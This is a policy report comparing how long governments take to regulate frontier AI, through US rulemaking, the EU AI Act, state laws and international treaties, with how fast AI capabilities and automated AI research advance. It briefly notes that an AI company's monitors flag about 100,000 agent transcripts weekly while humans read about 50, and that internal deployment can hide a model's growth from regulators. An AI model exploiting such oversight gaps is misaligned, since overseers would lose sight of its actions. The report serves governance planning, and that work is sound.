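# How fast governments can make rules for frontier AI, compared with how fast frontier AI changes

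## What has to happen between a warning and a rule in force?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through statutes, agency rules and international agreements, which usually take months or years to make. The leading AI companies release stronger models every few months. Whether a rule arrives in time depends on how those two durations compare and on how early anyone outside the companies can detect a change.

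The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing software or working through a physics problem. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. As new models are released, a frontier model may become ordinary within a year.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The report is a scientific assessment for governments, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They give the example of compute thresholds, which some rules use to impose stricter duties on models trained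 with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers, which these thresholds do not count. The report's organisers began publishing interim updates because one report a year could not capture the pace of change, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer.

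### The stages of a response

Response time is the time from the first observable sign of a problem to a binding rule that changes what developers do. It has six stages, and a delay in any of them delays the rule.

Someone has to notice the change. When it happens inside an AI company, an employee or an automated monitor is normally the one to notice, but even they may miss it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that each week Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of work by its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), of which people read about 50.

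Officials then have to find out what has happened inside a company. The time between an event and their learning of it is called the observation lag, and it depends heavily on what the law requires companies to report. The lag matters most for internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Under SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, a company must report a safety incident within 15 days but sends the state summaries of its internal use only once a quarter. As of January 2026, the law did not define which changes to a system require an update between summaries. If an internal model became much more capable without a safety incident, officials might not learn of it until the next summary.

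Officials then have to decide to act, which means judging whether the sign is real, whether it calls for a rule and which body has the authority to make one. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so officials who act early may adopt a useless or harmful measure, and those who wait may leave the public exposed.

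Writing and adopting the rule is often the longest stage. An adopted rule may not take effect for some time, because lawmakers often delay the start date so that companies can prepare. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but some of the act's duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 and others from August 2028.

Finally, companies have to comply. This stage gets less attention than drafting, perhaps wrongly. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). The experts largely agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope.

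Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a similar division for robots. Liu's observational lag is the time until the effects of new machines become reliably visible, and the institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Liu adds a "distributive" lag, the wait before support reaches affected workers, which has no counterpart here. Liu counts opening a formal review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. For frontier AI, counting a review is too generous, since a developer can carry on as before while it proceeds. Liu also warns that a government may respond quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of what they do.

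### Warning time

Warning time is the time between an observable milestone and the point by which a rule must be in force to matter. The milestone might be the first month in which AI agents run most of a company's experiments. The end point might be the training of a model that the company could no longer reliably control. The basic condition is that warning time must be at least as long as the stages of the response added together:

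warning time ≥ noticing + informing officials + deciding + writing and adopting + taking effect + complying

To illustrate the condition with invented round numbers, suppose the milestone occurs on January 1 and the stages take as long as the table shows.

| Stage | Months (invented) |
|---|---|
| Company staff notice the change | 1 |
| Officials learn of it | 3 |
| Officials decide to act | 4 |
| An agency writes and adopts a rule | 12 |
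| The rule takes effect | 2 |
| Companies comply | 2 |
| Total response time | 24 |

If the end point comes 30 months after the milestone, the rule changes companies' behaviour six months before it. If the end point comes 18 months after the milestone, the rule is six months late. Better reporting alone would not be enough in the second case, because removing the entire four-month observation lag would still leave a response of 20 months.

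Adding up the time each stage takes can overstate the delay, because stages overlap and companies may act early. An agency can begin drafting before its leaders have formally decided, and a company that expects a rule may change its practice before the rule is in force. The sum can also understate the delay, because a legislature may reject a bill, in which case the response never arrives. A government can only estimate the end point in advance, so planning for exactly 24 months of warning leaves no room for error.

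### Why much of the delay is deliberate

Most governments could make rules faster than they do. They are slow because they have chosen procedures that take time, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Regulators consult outsiders because they often know less about an industry than the firms in it, and publishing a draft gives others a chance to find mistakes. In the usual US procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. Agencies also gather evidence because a company that dislikes a rule can challenge it in court, and a judge may strike down a rule that the agency cannot justify. Elected members must approve legislation, and they have other business and disagree with one another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains about the effects of this caution but accepts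 the case for it, writing that governments have "grave powers" and that it is usually best that they do not use them hastily.

Faster procedures can weaken democratic legitimacy or be open to abuse. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) discusses a proposal, made during the drafting of the AI Act, to let the European Commission add to the areas and uses that count as high-risk. This would have avoided a full legislative procedure for each change, but with some loss of democratic legitimacy, because the Commission could act without the active approval of the Parliament and the member states' Council. Either body could still object before a change took force. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed emergency powers over AI research could let a government slow every company except the one it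 favours.

So saving a month is more useful in some stages than in others. Cutting the comment period removes a check on error, whereas cutting the observation lag mainly removes some commercial secrecy, a much smaller loss that companies can limit by reporting to officials in confidence.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Legal scholars were worrying about it well before the current AI companies existed. Many later writers cite the version in Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), though Ojanen and colleagues credit a 2009 work by Larry Downes. Marchant argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others escape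 meaningful oversight.

The AI Act came close to the second outcome. The Verfassungsblog article recounts that the Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared the following year. In December 2023, in the last weeks of negotiation, the EU institutions were still arguing over whether and how to include frontier models. They did include them, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The episode supports a weaker version of the pacing problem than Marchant's, in which lawmakers can take account of a surprise if they have not yet finished the law and have time to argue over it.

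Faster rulemaking would still leave another obstacle, known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, attributes the later difficulty to people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and have an interest in its continued use.

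The risk of legislating too early, one half of the dilemma, is real. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Amodei describes a similar problem in AI policy in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the main risks. The company therefore backed transparency laws first, and in 2026 called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic would be subject to such laws, so its account of when to introduce them calls for some care, but the Audio Home Recording Act suggests that the worry about acting too early is sound.

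Winter and Bullock oppose strict early regulation, but they point out that recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Genus and Stirling list the remedies Collingridge proposed for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and favouring choices that society can later correct. But the dilemma does mean that governments can't meet the warning-time condition simply by writing detailed rules much sooner, because those rules could be in force on time and still be wrong.

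### Why automated AI research makes timing matter more

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines it broadly as any use of AI to speed up the scientific and engineering work of improving AI. Pistillo and colleagues divide the work into carrying out research tasks, reviewing the results, and deciding what to study or release. They say companies have handed over most of the research tasks but little of the decision-making. That may be changing. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That rise took six months, half the time the invented agency above needed to write its rule.

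Other technologies have helped to improve themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which run better chip-design software. They think AI differs because it could take over a growing share of the research, eventually perhaps all of it, and because an improved system can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas better hardware has to wait for factories. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it could produce what they call an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances take months or less. The group includes researchers at universities and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

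This means that warning time can shrink after the warning has come. In the invented example, suppose the end point is 30 months away at today's pace of progress. If automation doubles the pace from the day of the milestone, the same progress takes 15 months. The response still takes 24 months, because faster research does not shorten comment periods or court deadlines, so a margin of six months becomes a shortfall of nine. In general, if the end point is P months away at today's pace and research runs s times faster, warning time is P/s months. In this example, any speedup above 1.25 makes the rule late.

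Automated research also tends to begin where officials cannot see it. A public release produces user complaints, outside tests, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals, and that what a company does with its best model in private helps determine what it can release next, and when. CSET likewise found that companies often use new models for their own research before the public gets them. A government that treats public release as the first sign may already have lost part of its warning time.

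How much AI progress will accelerate is still disputed. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. Good ideas may get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more, however capable the system that planned it. Experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop did not agree on whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off. CSET judged that their assumptions about how AI research works differed so much that new data might not lead them to agree. If so, better reporting would shorten the observation lag, but officials would still argue over whether to act.

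## How long do agencies and legislatures take to make a binding rule?

The hypothetical agency in the earlier example took 12 months to write and adopt its rule. Real US agencies often adopt a rule within 12 months of publishing a draft, but the work before the draft can take another 12 months. An agency can also write binding rules only where a legislature has given it the authority, and legislation takes time too. The European Union took more than three years to adopt its AI Act, and another two years passed before the European Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model.

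### Notice-and-comment rulemaking, step by step

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rulemaking procedure for US federal agencies, and later statutes and presidential orders have added to it. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides the process into three phases.

In the first phase, the agency works out whether it needs a rule. A new statute may require one, or a regulated company may petition for one. Staff gather information and write a concept document that tells their managers the options and the resources the work would take. Rulemaking usually begins officially when managers approve that document. Officials told GAO that this early work has no fixed length and sometimes makes up a major portion of the process.

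In the second phase, lawyers, economists and technical specialists draft the proposed rule and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. They also carry out the analyses that other laws require. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency must examine the effects on small organisations, and under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it needs approval from the White House budget office before it can impose new requirements to supply information. The paperwork requirement could matter for AI because many of the duties lawmakers have proposed for developers involve reporting.

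A draft that counts as "significant" also goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the budget office, which generally has 90 days to review it. A rule can be significant because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or because it raises novel legal or policy issues, as a frontier AI rule very likely would. When GAO wrote, independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not have to submit their rules to OIRA. After the review, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

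In the third phase, the public comments on the proposal, and the agency either changes the rule or answers the comments when it publishes the final version. If the comments lead to large changes, staff may have to revise their analyses. A significant rule then goes to OIRA a second time. The final rule states when it takes effect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that it tracks 14 milestones before a proposed rule and only four or five after it, which suggests that more of the work comes before the proposal. An agency can skip notice and comment if it finds good cause, and some agencies issue interim final rules, which are binding immediately.

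### Why estimates of the length differ

Published estimates of how long agencies take to make a rule range from about one year to about four. The lowest comes from Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin, and *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* in The Regulatory Review describes their work. They timed each rule from the published draft to the final version, using the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of the rules that agencies are working on.

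Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, timed 361 "major" rules, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million. They started counting when a rule first appeared in the Unified Agenda, which can be well before a draft exists. Sam Batkins of the American Action Forum did the same in *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?*, published in The Regulatory Review, and separated out the rules with extended comment periods. Batkins also counted 361 major rules from roughly the same years and used one of the same examples, so the two articles probably describe the same dataset and should not count as independent measurements.

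The consumer group Public Citizen analysed more than 20 years of Unified Agenda data and summarised the results in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). GAO instead chose 16 significant rules at random from a handful of agencies and asked officials when work on each had begun.

| Measurement | Rules counted | Counting starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Notice-and-comment rules from all agencies | Published draft | Median 12 months, mean 18 months |
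| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days (13 months) |
| Batkins | Probably the same 361 rules | First listing | Median 795 days with an extended comment period, 351 days without |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First listing | Mean 2.4 years, or 4.4 years with an advance notice |
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Agency's estimate of when work began | Mean just over 4 years |

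Much of the variation in estimates comes from where the count starts. GAO timed the same 16 rules from two starting points. They took from half a year to nearly five years from the published draft to the final rule, but from about one year to nearly 14 from the start of work. For most of them, preparing the draft took at least as long as the steps after it. One Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, on drug labelling for physicians, took 13 years, fewer than five of them after the draft. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all agencies or all rules, but doubling the draft-to-final time is a reasonable first estimate of the total. That would turn the Yackees' median of 12 months into about two years.

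Cato and Public Citizen both count from the first listing, but Cato reports a median of 13 months and Public Citizen a mean of 29. The figures differ partly because a few very slow rules raise a mean far above the median. In Cato's sample, 46% of the rules took less than a year, but 34 rules took between five and ten years and six took more than ten. Cato's median also includes 22 rules that agencies issued in final form before listing them. Without those, it rises to 440 days.

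The two studies also cover different years. Cato's data end before 2015, while Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took an average of 3.4 years if completed in 2015 and 3.8 years if completed in the first half of 2016. Rulemaking may have slowed down, or the averages may have risen because agencies finished a few very old projects, such as the workplace standard on silica dust, which took the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) more than 19 years.

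The choice of agency could affect how long a frontier AI rule takes more than any of these factors. The Yackees found a median of three months from draft to final rule at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and 24 months at the FDA. In GAO's sample, measured from the start of work, the SEC's four rules averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation's just over three years, the EPA's five and a half years and the FDA's seven years. The Yackees suspect that each agency's habits and culture explain some of the variation. Cato's analysts say OSHA is extremely slow partly because it expects strong industry resistance to nearly everything it does and so proceeds very deliberately. An AI regulator would probably face well-funded companies with strong views about its rules, so OSHA may be a closer comparison than NOAA.

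An AI rule would also tend to have features associated with delay. Agencies extend comment periods for controversial and expensive rules, and Batkins found that rules with extensions took more than twice as long at the median. Batkins describes the extension as a symptom of delay rather than its cause, since an extra 30 to 60 days cannot explain a difference of more than 400 days. Public Citizen's finding about advance notices, in which an agency asks for views before drafting a rule, doesn't establish a cause either. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* points out that the extra step might slow a rule down, or agencies might use it for the complicated ones. Either way, a new rule on a new subject that companies contest is more likely to take two to four years than Cato's 13 months.

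Lawsuits can add to these times. Cato's analysts excluded them, arguing that litigation is external to the regulatory process, and every other estimate in the table also stops when the agency publishes the final rule. That is fair for judging how well agencies work, but it leaves out part of the response time, because an agency that loses in court has to redo some of the work. Cato gives the example of an EPA rule on mercury, which lost at the Supreme Court over its treatment of costs.

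If the hypothetical agency took GAO's average time instead of 12 months, the total response would take about five years rather than two. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the early work GAO counts overlaps with the stage when officials decide whether to act.

### The ossification debate

Many scholars of administrative law believe that rulemaking has "ossified". On this view, courts demand ever more analysis and Congress and the White House add procedures, so each rule takes so much time and staff that agencies struggle to make rules at all. If this is right, even an agency with full legal authority to regulate frontier AI might rarely make rules for it.

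The Yackees have done most of the research that questions ossification. An earlier study of theirs covered every non-routine rule that federal agencies began over nearly two decades, and The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports that the results cast doubt on whether the effect exists. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) goes further back, to rules that the Department of the Interior made between 1950 and 1990. Across all agencies, they found a median time from draft to final rule of ten months in 1987, and it stayed between nine and 13 months over the next twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with a process that keeps getting slower.

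Cato's analysts also think the problem of slow rulemaking is overstated, but unlike most people who write about it, they would like more obstacles, because hasty rules come with worse analysis. Their best evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in 2010. Agencies issued 61 major final rules under the two laws between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. The analysts conclude that an administration can move a rule quickly when it wants to.

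The main reply is *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, by a law professor who admits to not being neutral on the question. It argues that the Yackees misunderstand the hypothesis and measure only the time between proposal and final rule. An agency that fears a lawsuit will do much of its extra analysis before it publishes a proposal, so their measure leaves that work out. In GAO's cases, this earlier period is often longer than the one the Yackees measure.

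Timing only finished rules also leaves out the rules that agencies abandon or never begin. Batkins, for instance, removed from the sample many entries that agencies had marked as completed but had in fact withdrawn. The process could become much harder without changing the median time if agencies responded by attempting only the rules they could finish.

For frontier AI, the Yackees' critics have the stronger case, because response time includes the work done before the draft. The Yackees are probably right that the public part of the process has not grown longer. Neither side can say with much confidence what causes the delay. Legal Planet lists technical difficulty, procedure and politics as possible causes but finds no hard evidence on how much each contributes. GAO did little better, because the agencies it visited kept few records of the time or staff they spent on each requirement.

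A Legal Planet analysis compared average rulemaking times with OIRA's review times for several years and found that formal review took between 3% and 9% of the total for economically significant rules, with an average of 5.8%. Abolishing formal review would therefore save less than two months on a rule that takes 2.4 years, the average Public Citizen found. It might save more, because OIRA also gets involved informally and agencies spend time preparing for review. But removing a single formal step looks like a weak way to speed up rulemaking, and the 2010 laws suggest that political priority does more.

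### The EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement

EU laws normally go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on it. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in meetings called trilogues until they agree, and then both institutions vote on the result.

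The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers 415 EU laws from the 2019–2024 term. They took 20 months on average from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding those that Parliament handled under its urgent procedure. Laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives similar figures for the previous term, 18 and 39 months, so the pace seems fairly stable.

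The AI Act took 38 months. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and, for the later stages, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The date of Parliament's position comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
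| December 6, 2022 | Council adopts its position | 20 |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| December 9, 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | 32 |
| March 13, 2024 | Parliament approves the text | 35 |
| May 21, 2024 | Council approves the text | 37 |
| June 13, 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the act | 38 |
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
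| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices apply | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules apply; fines for providers of general-purpose models become possible | 63 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | 87 |

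The trilogues had a reputation for being gruelling and ended in a three-day session, but they took only about six of the 38 months. The Council spent more than three times as long agreeing its own position. Another six months passed between the political agreement and the signature, while lawyers and linguists checked the text and Parliament and the Council voted on it. An outsider could have known nearly all of the law's requirements in December 2023, so a company could have started preparing then.

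The act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant here and have a shorter history than the act as a whole. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Council's text of December 2022 added provisions for AI systems that can be used for many purposes. Parliament's text of June 2023 then added a layered set of rules for general-purpose AI, including foundation models, the broad models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Counting from the Council's text, the first binding duties took 32 months and enforcement took 44. Lawmakers would presumably have taken longer if they had not had an unfinished bill to amend.

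### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. By then, companies were supposed to have technical standards that described in detail how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first of the standards appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

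The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI inside products such as medical devices. In the law, Parliament and the Council blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission proposed the change on November 19, 2025, as part of a wider package, and the law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

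Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus's changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the omnibus left those demands in place. Someone who wants strict rules could object instead that the duties will arrive seven years after the Commission proposed them. In both cases, adopting the law did not settle when the duties would start, because the date depended on work by other bodies and was pushed back when they fell behind.

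This problem has not yet affected general-purpose models. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give a company the same legal presumption of compliance with the act that following a standard would.

The omnibus is also evidence that the EU can legislate fairly quickly. Its institutions went from proposal to signature in under eight months, a third of the average time. They also used it to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on the ban on May 7, 2026, and it began to apply on December 2, about a year after the omnibus was proposed. Few politicians would oppose such a ban, and the AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices they could add it to. A disputed and technically difficult duty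 on frontier developers would lack at least the first of these advantages.

### California, New York and China

US states have moved faster than the EU, with much shorter and milder laws. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, was introduced in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes to the text. The version agreed at signing set a start date of January 1, 2027, about 22 months after the bill was introduced. Both states took nine months to adopt their laws, but California's took effect three months later, while New York's will take effect about 12 months later.

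These figures leave out SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by the same California senator. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom asked for an expert report, which appeared in June 2025, and signed SB 53 three months later. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took almost two years to bring a frontier AI law into effect.

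The requirements changed during the legislative process. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. In July 2025 legislators amended it to require companies to hire outside evaluators, but they removed that requirement before the final vote. A similar requirement was dropped from RAISE. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already do, have passed. Illinois is a partial exception because the frontier AI bill it approved in 2026 requires outside evaluation. The short timelines of SB 53 and RAISE are therefore evidence of how quickly a state can require companies to disclose their practices, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could make developers stop doing something profitable.

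China's government was faster than any of them. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, issued the final version in July and brought it into force on August 15, about four months after the draft. These were administrative rules, which did not need the approval of an elected legislature, and the agency could build on its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover models that a company develops and keeps for internal use, which is where automated AI research would begin.

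### The US Congress

No comparable average exists for Congress, and one might not be very useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a bill's path into law as "rarely predictable". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress* reports that members introduced 16,601 measures in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, and 2% became law. A bill that has not passed when the two-year term ends has to start again in the next one.

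Deadlines seem to matter more than the age of a bill. The Pew Research Center found that 151 of the same Congress's 344 laws (44%) passed in its last two months. That share was unusually high, but it suggests that someone planning around a federal AI law should follow the congressional calendar as well as the technology.

Congress had debated frontier AI but had not produced a general framework by June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ends. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 the White House issued an order inviting companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models. A bill creating new federal duties would join several frontier AI bills already pending.

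Even if Congress passes a law, companies may have to wait for the details. A statute can impose duties directly, as SB 53 does, or tell an agency to write them. After Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010, agencies took until the end of 2012 to issue 26 major final rules under it, even with the administration pushing them. So a federal response that goes through an agency could take a year or two in Congress, if it passes at all, and then two years or more of rulemaking.

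### Low, typical and high durations

The table lists the time to adoption and the time from adoption to effect in separate rows because lawmakers can choose the second much more freely. California gave companies three months to prepare, and the EU gave some companies four years. There are too few state laws and Chinese measures to call any of their figures typical. The US figures leave out court challenges and rules that agencies abandoned, and the figures for laws leave out bills that failed, so all of them make a binding rule look somewhat more likely to result than it is.

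| Route and period | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency rule, published draft to final rule | 3 months (median at the fastest large rulemaking agency) | 12 months (median) | Over 3 years (slowest tenth) |
| US agency rule, first listing or start of work to final rule | Under 1 year (46% of major rules) | 13 months (median) to 4 years (mean of GAO's cases) | 10 years or more |
| EU law, proposal to signature | 8 months (AI omnibus) | 24 months (mean without urgent files) | 39 months (mean at second reading) |
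| EU AI Act, entry into force to application | 6 months (bans) | 24 months (most rules) | 48 months (high-risk systems in products) |
| US state frontier AI law, introduction to signature | 9 months (SB 53 and RAISE) | Too few cases | 19 months (SB 53, counted from SB 1047) |
| US state frontier AI law, signature to effect | 3 months (SB 53) | Too few cases | 12 months (RAISE) |
| China's generative AI measures, draft to effect | 4 months | One case | One case |
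| US federal statute, introduction to signature | Varies widely | No law for about 98% of measures | No law |

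## How long does an international agreement take?

A government can regulate only the companies within its jurisdiction, and companies in several countries build advanced models. A government that restrains its own developers may worry that developers in a rival country will overtake them. Several proposals for slowing frontier AI therefore depend on international agreements, which have usually taken longer to make than domestic laws.

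### Four waits in making a treaty

A treaty involves four waits. The run-up lasts from the first proposal to the start of formal talks, and negotiation lasts from then until signature. During ratification, governments get domestic approval to be bound by the treaty, which enters into force once enough of them have done so. The fourth wait ends when someone can check whether the parties are complying.

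The table gives the dates of these waits for six agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles. The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement covers preparation for pandemics, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

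| Agreement and first proposal | Months to formal talks | Months of talks to signature | Months to entry into force | Months to working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, October 1958 | 82 (August 1965) | 34 (July 1968) | 20 (March 1970) | 23 (February 1972) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1968 | About 140 (March 1980) | 154 (January 1993) | 52 (April 1997) | 1–2 (June 1997) |
| Montreal Protocol, April 1983 | 43 (December 1986) | 9 (September 1987) | 15 (January 1989) | 18 (June 1990) |
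| INF Treaty, December 1979 | 24 (November 1981) | 72 (December 1987) | 6 (June 1988) | 1 (July 1988) |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, November 2020 | 15 (February 2022) | 39, to adoption only (May 2025) | Needs 60 ratifications | No inspections |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2019 | 31 (April 2022) | 29 (September 2024) | More than 12 | No inspections; parties report on themselves |

Some of these dates involve judgement. The run-up to the NPT starts with an Irish proposal at the United Nations, and the run-up to the INF Treaty starts with a NATO offer to negotiate. NPT verification starts with the treaty's first safeguards agreement, which covered Finland. The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, so the table uses the date the parties adopted a provisional procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules. Countries could not sign the Pandemic Agreement when the World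 Health Assembly adopted it, because they still had to negotiate an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits from studying them.

These six cases show the range but are little help in estimating the average. All six also reached an agreed text, which many proposals do not. Governments have discussed a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons since 1993 without negotiating one in earnest.

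The best systematic evidence on duration covers trade, which governments negotiate constantly. Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated in 2016 that US trade agreements took, on average, about a year and a half to negotiate and more than three and a half years from the start of talks to implementation. These averages leave out the time before talks began, which was the longest stage for the NPT and the Montreal Protocol.

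None of the six agreements was fast at every stage. The Montreal Protocol took more than three and a half years to reach formal talks, then nine months to negotiate. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, then entered into force within six months of signature. An agreement that matched the shortest time in every column would take 31 months from proposal to verification, longer than the 24-month domestic response in the invented example.

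### What made the fast stages fast

The INF Treaty had two parties, so it needed only two ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took more than four years to get them. Economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose found that trade negotiations also last longer when more countries take part. But having few parties does not guarantee speed. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and did not return to arms talks until March 1985. The treaty became achievable in February 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to US missile defence as part of the same deal. The two sides signed it less than ten months later.

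Earlier talks also helped. Countries had spent years negotiating the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. When the Montreal negotiations opened, the delegates already knew one another's positions and much of the science, so the nine months of talks are a poor guide to how quickly governments could agree on a new subject.

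Verification began quickly where governments had prepared it in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union could already count large missiles by satellite, and they wrote detailed inspection rules into the INF Treaty. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, while the Senate was still considering the treaty. A commission set up the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate during the four years before the convention took effect. The NPT left each country's safeguards agreement to later negotiations, so its first inspections had to wait for those agreements.

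An AI agreement between the United States and China would share the INF Treaty's advantage of having only two parties, but compliance would be harder to verify. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The INF Treaty also banned all the missiles it covered, so any that an inspector found was a violation. Under an AI agreement, companies would presumably keep using the models they already had, so finding AI chips in use would not be enough to show a violation.

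### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

Countries normally change a treaty by amending it, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster route, called adjustment, for chemicals it already controls.

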